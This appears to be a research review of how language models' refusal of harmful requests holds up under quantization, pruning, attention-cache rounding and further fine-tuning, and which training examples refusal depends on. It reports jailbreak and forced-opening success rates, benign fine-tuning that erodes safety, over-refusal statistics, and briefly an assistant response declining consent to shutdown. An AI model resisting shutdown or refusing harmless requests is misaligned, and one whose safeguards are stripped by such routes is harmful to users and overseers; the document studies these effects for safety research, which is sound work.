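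Two of the models changed, in opposite directions. After a forced opening, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, as scored by a judge model. Human labels showed a larger rise of 19 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B didn't change in that setting, but it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts at 4 bits, down from 45.0%. It also refused about 6 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

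Kaya then computed the rounding error *E*, which is the rounded weight minus the original weight *W*, and built full-precision models with altered versions of that error:

new weights = *W* + *a* × *E*

Setting *a* to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model. Setting it to −1 reverses every error, so a weight that rounding pushed up moves down by the same amount. Setting it to ½ halves the errors, and setting it to 2 doubles them. Kaya also made three models by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights, and three by replacing them with bell-curve noise of the same overall size.

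| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Bell-curve noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

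The numbers are percentage-point changes in harmful compliance. Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result with the real error.

The margin account can explain this pattern. If *g*ⱼ is again the margin's sensitivity to each weight, an error of *a* × *E* shifts the margin by *a* × Σ *g*ⱼ*E*ⱼ, so the shift is proportional to *a* and changes sign when the error is reversed. Shuffling keeps the errors the same size but breaks their alignment with the sensitivities, so the sum can be positive or negative. The effects of the random versions average close to zero because they go in different directions, but a single version can have a large effect. One noisy version of Llama became 6.5 points more compliant.

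On average, the reversed, shuffled and noisy versions did not lower refusal, which is evidence against refusals being fragile entries that any damage of this size would erase. Llama is a partial exception, since up to a third of its shift, about 3 points, did not reverse with the error. But that part of the shift was toward less compliance, and losing refusals would have increased compliance.

The changes within each model were also mostly in one direction. Llama's outcome changed on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and 54 of those changes were from complying to not complying. If the model stored a separate response for each kind of request in unrelated weights, rounding those weights should have moved some responses toward refusal and others away from it, in more equal numbers. The imbalance suggests that the decisions share weights. But they may share only the last step, because many different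 refusals begin with the same few words.

Changes in refusal did not track general damage either. The half-size error barely affected how well Llama predicted ordinary replies, yet it reduced compliance by almost 6 points. MXFP4 harmed prediction the most but did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-opening result. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and llama.cpp's 4-bit format reproduced neither, which matches Kadadekar's results for that format. Developers can't infer these effects from the bit count, so they have to test each compressed copy against its original.

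### How many lost refusals become harmful answers

A reply counted as a non-refusal may still be harmless, or may be a refusal that the detector missed. Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. The first detector Abbas and colleagues used found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had identified in a sample chosen partly to expose its failures. It missed some because one family of models used curly apostrophes, which didn't match the list, and others because they began after the first 200 characters, which were all the detector checked. A corrected detector found 80%.

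This kind of error can create a false effect if its rate changes with compression. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, but writes longer preambles after it. A detector that finds 90% of the refusals before quantization and 80% of those after would record a fall from 54% to 48%, even though the refusal rate had not changed.

To correct for such errors, Abbas and colleagues used 90 replies to harmful requests that two people had labeled. They sorted all their models' replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether a safety classifier found harm. The labeled replies gave the share of each group that was truly harmful, and the researchers weighted these shares by the size of the groups:

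estimated harmful rate = Σ (share of replies in group *k*) × (harmful share of labeled replies in group *k*)

Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, refusal measured by the corrected detector fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, according to the human-calibrated estimate. Another 1.0 point of the fall came from replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 points came from refusals that the detector missed. At 8 bits, refusal rose slightly.

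The 2.6-point estimate depends on replies in the same group being equally likely to be harmful before and after compression, which can't be confirmed from the labels. If the harmful share within each group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The annotators also agreed only modestly before settling their differences. Corrections don't always shrink an effect. Kaya's judge model missed many replies that a human reader counted as harmful, often because a length limit had cut them off just as the tested model began to comply.

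Individual models differed widely from the average. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 63% of the requests at full precision, and its refusal rate fell by 18.5 points as measured by the corrected detector. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% and lost less than 1 point. The margin account would predict this if a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests also does so by wide margins, although a refusal rate is only a rough guide to the margin of each refusal.

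### Collapse in the attention cache

Developers also compress the data a model stores while it runs. For each token it has processed, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which its attention layers use to process later text. In long conversations, this cache takes up a lot of memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cached numbers without changing the weights in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance.

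Refusal collapsed at 2 bits in models that had lost few refusals at higher precision. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2. Llama 3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2. Size delayed the collapse in some families but didn't prevent it, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still lost 98.4% at 2 bits.

Whether refusal went first varied by model. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 predicted text much worse but kept almost all its refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost refusals and predictive ability together, and its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits. The Mistral result fits the prediction that refusals disappear while general ability remains, and the Llama result contradicts it.

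Random noise around a fixed margin can't explain the worst of these losses. Noise that averages zero is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it, so it flips a refusal at most half the time, however large it becomes. A loss of 92% therefore requires a systematic shift toward answering or a breakdown of the computation that produces the decision. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found such a breakdown when they rounded weights to 2 bits.

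A uniform push toward answering can't be the whole explanation, because some models also began to refuse harmless requests. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the harmful ones it had previously refused. It therefore refused harmless requests more readily than harmful ones, unless the classifier mislabeled broken text. Either way, the model could still refuse requests but had lost the ability to refuse the right ones. Erasing a list of memorized harmful cases would not have made it refuse harmless requests.

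### Pruning takes some refusals and adds others

Early studies of compression mostly measured aspects of safety other than refusal. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated compressed models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness and, according to Abbas and colleagues, found moderate quantization largely benign. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared four pruning methods with three quantization methods. Quantization mostly preserved the models' toxicity and bias scores, while pruning changed them considerably at the same compression rate. Heavily pruned models sometimes scored as almost free of toxicity because they no longer wrote intelligible English. On refusal tests, garbled replies can instead make a model look less safe, because they contain no refusal phrase.

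The first surprise about refusal itself was that moderate pruning could increase it. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used a method known as Wanda, which gives each weight a score:

importance = |weight| × size of the inputs that pass through it

Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores within each output's group. The researchers pruned 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three chat models, without retraining, and gave the models 225 harmful tasks inside each of ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2 Chat refused more often as pruning rose to 20%, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Mistral, which had refused the least before pruning, did not improve.

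Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that pruning made the model depend less on irrelevant detail and helped it apply its safety training to disguised requests. This explanation fits a general rule better than a list of memorized exceptions. But a model can also refuse more jailbreaks because it has become more likely to refuse in general, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing the model on matched harmless requests.

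More recent results for ordinary pruning show changes in both directions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, removed the smallest 10% or 20% of weights from six chat models and gave each model 100 harmful prompts. They emphasize the refusals that disappeared, which reached 14 of 100 in the worst case. They also report how many prompts changed outcome at all, and subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number of new ones. Summed over all six models, or 600 prompts, the counts are:

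| Pruning | Outcomes that changed | Refusal lost | Refusal gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of weights | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| 20% of weights | 84 | 44 | 40 |

The models lost dozens of individual refusals, but new refusals offset most of them, so the combined refusal rate hardly moved. If compression removed memorized exceptions, the models should have lost refusals and gained few new ones. The counts look more like borderline decisions tipping in both directions. However, the detector treated words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" as signs of refusal, so it would have counted a harmful answer with a warning attached as a refusal.

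Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, compared refusal directly with other abilities. They used a harsher method that removes whole blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. Four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters lost between an eighth and a quarter of their blocks. The safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers harmless ones, so a model that answers everything gets 50%. The last column corrects for the score a model could get without any ability.

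| Ability | Share of original score kept | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Mathematics | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| Structured output | 4–49% | 4–49% |
| Instruction following | 20–66% | 20–66% |
| Factual knowledge | 57–87% | −5% to 68% |
| Safety | 75–85% | 29–64% |

The models refused 66–97% of unsafe requests before compression and 29–51% afterward. But refusal was far from the first ability lost, since function calling and mathematics almost disappeared in every model. Mathematics makes up much more of a training recipe like Olmo 3's than safety data does, so its early loss is hard to reconcile with any theory in which what was trained least is lost first.

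Refusal has an advantage in this comparison because it takes only a few words at the start of a reply. A model has to get every step right to solve a mathematics problem, and one wrong character can spoil a function call. Slight damage at each step will therefore hurt mathematics more, even if both abilities are equally robust. Dhoka and colleagues also didn't judge whether the pruned models' answers to unsafe requests were harmful, so some lost refusals may have been replaced by useless text.

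The researchers briefly retrained the pruned models on a million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of data, one of which mixed harmful and harmless requests. Safety scores recovered to at least 96% of their original values in all four models, while mathematics scores recovered to only 15–38%. The harmful requests in the retraining data came from a different source than the test requests, so the models had regained refusals for requests outside the retraining set. They would struggle to do this if each refusal needed its own stored example. One Qwen model retrained under a different plan, without safety data, refused only 50% of unsafe requests, compared with 97% before pruning.

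All these methods choose weights without regard to refusal. Targeted methods can have much larger effects in either direction. For example, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights linked to unsafe output. The method raised refusal on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

### Which refusals are lost?

Averages can't show whether compression erases the rare kinds of refusal or weakens all of them. The best evidence about individual refusals concerns their margins at the first token of the reply, which measure how strongly the model favored refusing. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) measured these margins and compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model, and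 the noise model predicted too few flips. Shewale and colleagues found that flips in reward models were also concentrated at small margins.

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones should usually sit closer to a model's refusal threshold than blatant requests for help with a crime. Abbas and colleagues gave their models 250 such harmless requests. When compressed to 4 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused a net 38 fewer of them (15.2 percentage points) but only about four fewer of 520 harmful requests, so nearly all the refusals it lost were over-refusals. Qwen2.5-0.5B instead refused 22.4 points more of the harmless requests, with hardly any change on the harmful ones. Shifting a single threshold would produce both patterns if the harmful requests lay far from it.

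A weakly held refusal isn't necessarily a rare one, so this evidence doesn't show whether rare kinds of request are more vulnerable. Two other checks come closer to testing memorization. In the first, Kaya used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests that includes both plain wordings and rewritten versions of the same questions. If refusals depended on memorized wordings, compression should affect plain and rewritten requests differently. Either group could be affected more, because the plain requests would have more stored refusals to lose, while the rewritten ones might depend on weaker matches. Six comparisons, covering three models and two 4-bit formats, found no statistically significant difference. But the intervals typically extended 5 points or more on either side of the estimate, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the rewritten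 requests shifted by 1.0 point relative to the plain ones, with an interval from −5.6 to +7.9.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether their models had memorized AdvBench, which was public before the models existed. The first test compared the probability a model assigned to the requests in their published order and in random orders, since a model that had memorized the file should give the published order a higher probability. The second test measured the probability of the least predictable tokens in each request. If even those tokens get a high probability, the text was probably in the model's training data. Neither test found significant evidence that memorization explained the refusals or how they changed at 4 bits. In SmolLM2-1.7B, where about 146 outcomes changed, scores from the second test identified the changed outcomes no better than chance.

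That result rules out one narrow explanation, which concerns whether a model remembers the text of a test question. It doesn't test whether the model learned to refuse that question from one particular safety example. A model might never have seen an AdvBench request and still refuse it because of a single similar case in its safety data. The check also has little statistical power in the models that changed least. In two of the eight, only about four outcomes changed.

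It is also hard to say which refusals a compressed model has lost, because many of them would return in another run. When Abbas and colleagues changed only the order in which an 8-bit SmolLM2-1.7B processed its requests, 35 of 520 labels changed. The model refused 15 requests only in the original order and 20 only in the new one. In Kaya's forced-opening test, two runs of the same uncompressed model with random sampling differed on 15–19% of requests. Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem with images by comparing the most common labels from 30 networks.

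None of these experiments sorts lost refusals by how often each kind of harm appeared in safety training, which is the most important comparison for testing the long-tail account. Researchers could make this comparison using an open model with published safety data. They could count the training examples for each kind of harm, measure the margins of the original model's refusals, and compress the model in several ways with repeated runs. They would then have to compare rare and common kinds with similar margins, to rule out lower confidence on unfamiliar requests as the explanation. If rare kinds still failed first under many different rounding errors, that would be much stronger evidence for memorized exceptions than any average.

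## Which training examples does refusal depend on?

Compression can show how robust a model's refusals are, but not which training examples produced them. Retraining the model without certain safety examples tests this more directly, but repeating that for each example would take far too much computation for a large language model. Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing an example with influence functions, a method from statistics.

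### Estimating what one example contributed

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over *N* examples as small as possible. Suppose a developer gives one example *z* a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize (1/*N*) Σ loss(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε × loss(*z*, θ)

Setting ε to 1/*N* adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/*N* removes the example. When ε is small, the best weights shift in proportion to it. If *f* measures a behavior, such as the log-probability of a refusal, the rate at which it changes is

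influence(*z* on *f*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇loss(*z*, θ)

so removing *z* changes *f* by about −influence/*N*.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇loss(*z*, θ) measures how fast the loss on this example changes with each weight. Training on the example moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, *H*, contains the curvature of the average loss for every pair of weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move far in directions of low curvature, where the movement barely raises the loss on the other examples, and only slightly in directions of high curvature. The last gradient, ∇*f*, converts that movement into a change in refusal.

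Suppose a model has only two weights. The training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the gradient of one example's loss is −1 for each. The log-probability of refusal rises at a rate of 2 with the first weight and 1 with the second. The first weight contributes 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 to the example's influence and the second contributes 1 × 1/0.5 = 2, for a total of 2.5. The second weight contributes four times as much, even though refusal is less sensitive to it, because the rest of the data constrains it less. In a training set of 1,000 examples, removing this one would lower the log-probability of refusal by about 0.0025.

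For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 49 billion billion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC that works for models with up to 52 billion weights. It treats each layer separately and estimates the layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, of the kind that Merullo and colleagues later used to find the weights behind recitation. It then corrects the estimate along each main direction.

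Even a perfect calculation would not exactly predict the effect of retraining. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and the curvature in some directions can be zero or negative. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a version of the Hessian whose curvature is never negative and added a small constant to it. The result describes how a finished model would respond to a slight adjustment near its current weights.

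A memorized example could look unimportant for two reasons. The training data may contain near-copies that teach the model the same response, which also lowers the example's memorization score. Or the model may already fit the example almost perfectly, so the gradient of its loss is close to zero and the estimate of its influence can be tiny, even when retraining without the example would change the response.

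If refusal is memorized, it should depend on different training examples than if it follows a general rule. Suppose a model refuses a request for forged cargo papers. If it memorized that refusal, most of the influence should come from near-duplicates of the request in the safety data. If it follows a general rule, the influence should be spread over many varied examples, including refusals to help with bombs and malware, and no single example should matter much. A rule about surface cues would also spread the influence, but mainly over examples that share the request's wording.

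### More abstract influences in larger models

Before most of the current work on refusal, Grosse and colleagues took responses written by an AI assistant and searched millions of pretraining passages for those that most influenced a pretrained model to produce each response. In one response, the assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this response, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the response but had a similar theme. They included a scene in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave, and another in which a man is dying of thirst in a desert.

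Influence was concentrated in a small share of passages, but not in just a handful. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages, which is tens of thousands out of millions, accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. In a test of eight responses on the largest model, no passage was influential enough that one extra copy would raise the response's log-probability by 1.

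The method could detect memorized text. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the most influential training passages contained the same words. For the assistant's other responses, influence was spread across many training examples, and this probably wasn't just because the method missed copying, although Grosse and colleagues allow that the model could have memorized text in subtler ways.

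The largest model's influences reflected broad themes but could still depend rigidly on word order. A training passage that gave an English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation strongly influenced translation into Mandarin. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell by at least a factor of ten for the passages they tested.

More recently, in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models, one on a full dataset and one on the same data without any examples of a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to test whether influence functions picked out the examples that had taught the first model. On average the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. So an example ranked as highly influential for refusal may not be a refusal, and a varied list of influential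 examples is only suggestive evidence of a general rule.

### Tracing refusal to individual fine-tuning examples

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusal directly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of content. From 12,288 features in one layer they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the opening "I can't" from the activity of those features:

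*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *X* holds the feature activity for one prompt, *Y* holds the log-probabilities, and λ limits the size of the coefficients *w*. The researchers call *w* a symbolic policy because each coefficient links one kind of content to refusing or answering.

Next, they updated the model once on a single training pair, consisting of a request and a response, and estimated how the policy changed. With *U* = *X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*,

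Δ*w* ≈ *U*⁻¹(Δ*X*ᵀ*Y* + *X*ᵀΔ*Y* − Δ*U w*)

Habibi and colleagues measured how one more training step on an example changes a finished model. The update can change how the model represents the prompts (Δ*X*) or how readily it refuses them (Δ*Y*). The influence function instead estimates how the model would differ if it had been trained without the example.

They did this for 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmless requests paired with answers. Single examples often affected unrelated kinds of request. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests to characterize religious or ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and requests about copyright permission. If the model stored each refusal separately,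 training on one example shouldn't affect unrelated requests like this.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the policy summarizes the model poorly. On harmful prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing "refuse". On a balanced set, it improved more on the baseline, with 63.9% accuracy compared with 50%. The policy's coefficient for religious and ethnic groups also moved toward refusal after each of the 200 updates, including those that trained the model to answer harmless requests. Those examples contained no refusals, so some of the apparent spillover may come from refitting the policy's formula.

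The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the pairs and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They repeated this after removing pairs whose main effect seemed to fall on the wrong features, chosen either by a numerical threshold or by people who reviewed the flagged pairs. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply these counts:

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
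|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Pairs over the threshold removed | 96 | 36 |
| Pairs flagged by reviewers removed | 96 | 28 |

A hundred refusals were enough to make the model refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts, so it learned to refuse broadly. Removing the pairs that reviewers flagged reduced over-refusal, with only one fewer correct refusal. But the researchers ran each version once and did not try removing the same number of random pairs, so the improvement may come from training on fewer examples or a different mix of them.

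In their main analysis, Habibi and colleagues sorted influence by feature, not by how similar a training request was to a test request, so they did not measure whether near-duplicates had most of the influence.

### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned models on 64,000 examples and used influence functions to rank the examples by their influence on a target behavior. They then changed 1,600 examples (2.5%) from either end of the ranking and fine-tuned the same starting model again, with the data in the same order. They either changed an example's weight, by deleting it or counting it twice, or kept its request and replaced the response.

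The main target was abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question rests on a false premise. Deleting or doubling the chosen training examples had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved abstention the wrong way. Replacing the responses in those examples with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer" increased abstention in all four models. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

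| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to strengthen abstention, rewritten | Examples predicted to weaken it, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The gains were largest for the two kinds of question used to compute influence. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting influential examples often helped less than rewriting random ones. The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which end of the ranking the rewritten examples came from.

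Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment for refusal in OLMo2-7B. They computed influence using the average log-probability of refusals to 300 harmful prompts. In the table, "influential" means the 1,600 examples that the formula predicted would most strengthen refusal. The first three columns are safety scores on sets of harmful prompts, where higher is safer. XSTest checks for over-refusal.

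| Change to the 1,600 examples | HarmBench | WildGuard | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Influential, deleted | 82.5 | 94.7 | 78.4 | 47.2 |
| Random, deleted | 80.6 | 92.1 | 76.3 | 60.0 |
| Influential, counted twice | 81.6 | 92.4 | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| Influential, rewritten as refusals | 85.9 | 95.2 | 88.0 | 25.2 |
| Random, rewritten as refusals | 84.4 | 91.7 | 79.5 | 50.4 |
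| Influential, rewritten to comply | 41.6 | 51.4 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Random, rewritten to comply | 63.1 | 67.7 | 34.6 | 44.4 |

The deletions come closer than any earlier experiment to the removal test for refusal. Removing the 1,600 examples that supposedly gave refusal the most support changed the three safety scores by less than 2 points, and lowered them no more than removing random examples did. If each of those examples had supported its own set of refusals, the scores should have dropped. The remaining examples evidently taught much the same thing.

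This doesn't rule out memorization of rare cases. The researchers ranked examples by their effect on an average of 300 refusals, so an example that mattered a lot for one unusual request could rank low and stay in the data. Near-copies of the deleted examples may also have remained. The ranking may be unreliable too, as the weak results for abstention suggest.

Rewriting the responses in a random sample of the training examples to express compliance cut the model's HarmBench score by 21 points, even though most of its safety examples stayed the same. Roughly nine-tenths of that sample would be ordinary requests if the 64,000 examples have about the same share of safety data as the Tülu 3 mixture they resemble. The drop is hard to explain if the model memorized each refusal separately, but easy to explain if refusals share a general tendency that other training can weaken. However, the replacement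 responses only promised to help, in phrases like "I am fully ready to comply with your request". The model might have lost points by learning to make such promises without providing anything dangerous.

Rewriting the random examples as refusals barely changed any score. The model apparently learned refusals of ordinary requests as isolated exceptions, since it didn't start refusing more in general. Refusals of the influential requests generalized much more. The same procedure can therefore teach a model either exceptions or a broad tendency, and which one it learns seems to depend on whether the requests have something in common that it can use.

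It is unclear how much the added refusals increased over-refusal. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall in the XSTest score, from 51.6 to 25.2, to over-refusal, which is plausible for a model that has just learned to refuse more. But the score also fell to 25.2 when they rewrote the influential examples to comply, and over-refusal is unlikely to explain that. The score on a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts is also hard to interpret. It rose from 64.4 to 76.4 with added refusals and fell to 28.8 with added compliance. These changes fit a refusal rate better than a rate of helpful answers, yet the researchers define higher scores as better.

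Neither Habibi and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues measured how much influence came from near-duplicates. To do so, researchers could group the safety examples by their similarity to each refused request and add up the influence of each group. They could then delete all the near-duplicates together and retrain, since deleting only one could leave others that produce the same refusal.

### How many safety examples does refusal need?

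Varying the amount of safety data is a cruder test than tracing individual examples, but it doesn't depend on influence estimates. In one of the early experiments, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 made a large difference. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed.

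The safety examples also made the model over-refuse. With 2,000 of them, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of the experiment. Meta's researchers trained models on about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score improved as they added safety data, and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

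The paper calls safety "a long-tail issue", meaning that even rare failures can cause noticeable problems. The worst responses disappeared slowly, which fits that description. This could be because a model needs examples of each unusual kind of harm, or because more training strengthens refusal in general until the model refuses even the most difficult requests. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers increased all kinds of safety data together.

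Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether the choice of safety examples matters as well as their number. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues had built. The safety examples included refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, answers to harmless requests and needless refusals of harmless requests. When they used 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then compared random selection with a method that chose only such refusals and spread them evenly across categories of harm.

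| Safety examples | Harmfulness (0–4), random | Harmfulness, diverse refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, diverse refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

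With no safety examples, the harmfulness score was 2.37, and about 58% of deliberately disguised harmful prompts got an unsafe response (attack success). Most of the improvement came from the first 250 safety examples, and doubling them from 500 to 1,000 added little. We would expect this leveling off if refusal were a general rule.

Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. Part of its advantage may come from including more refusals, since a random sample also contains other kinds of example. Spreading random examples across the categories, without selecting for refusals, lowered attack success from 27.4% to 23.4% at 150 examples but by only 0.3 points at 500, probably because a random sample of 500 already covered every broad category. The categories are too broad to show whether a model needs examples of a specific rare harm, such as forging cargo papers, to refuse it.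 To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of examples of one narrow kind while holding the rest constant.

Bianchi and colleagues and Pham and colleagues mostly measured how harmful responses were, not how often models refused, so a safe but evasive answer also scores well. Pham and colleagues did count refusals of harmless prompts, and these refusals became more common as they added safety data.

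### What a few hundred examples can teach

Five hundred short examples are too few to teach a model from scratch what is wrong with fraud, poisoning and racial hatred. If training on them is enough to make the model decline many requests it has never seen, the model must already have concepts that group those requests together. Safety training then only has to connect an existing concept to a new response.

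There is some direct evidence that models learn the concepts behind refusal, and even refusal itself, before safety training. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models, which have been through pretraining but not chat or safety training, sometimes refuse harmful requests. Safety training can therefore work by making an existing response more likely. Web text includes people turning down bad requests and, more recently, conversations with chatbots, so base models may have learned to refuse by imitating either.

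Bianchi and colleagues saw something similar when they rephrased questions as instructions. Their model trained without safety examples gave safe replies when asked for its opinion, such as whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but tended to comply when instructed to write a reason why it is. Training on a few hundred refusals may be enough to make the model apply the views it already expresses to the instructions it receives.

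Refusal learned from one form of request may not transfer fully to another. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions like "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Only the form of the request differed, so the first model had the relevant concept but applied it unevenly.

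Learning from few examples also doesn't show which concept the model connected to refusal. Besides harm, pretraining teaches a model to recognize violent words, rude requests and the subject of crime. Each of these fits a few hundred typical safety examples almost as well as harm does, and a model could connect refusal to any of them just as quickly. The weed-killing question contains a violent word but is harmless, so a model that refuses it has probably connected refusal at least partly to the wrong concept.

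## Why does refusal fade when a model is trained further?

If safety training mostly links a new response to a concept the model already has, later training could weaken that link without changing the concept. Developers often fine-tune a chat model for their own task, and the model may refuse less afterward even if the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. They then measured how many harmful requests got an unsafe reply and how well the models did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

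| Model and method | Unsafe replies: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

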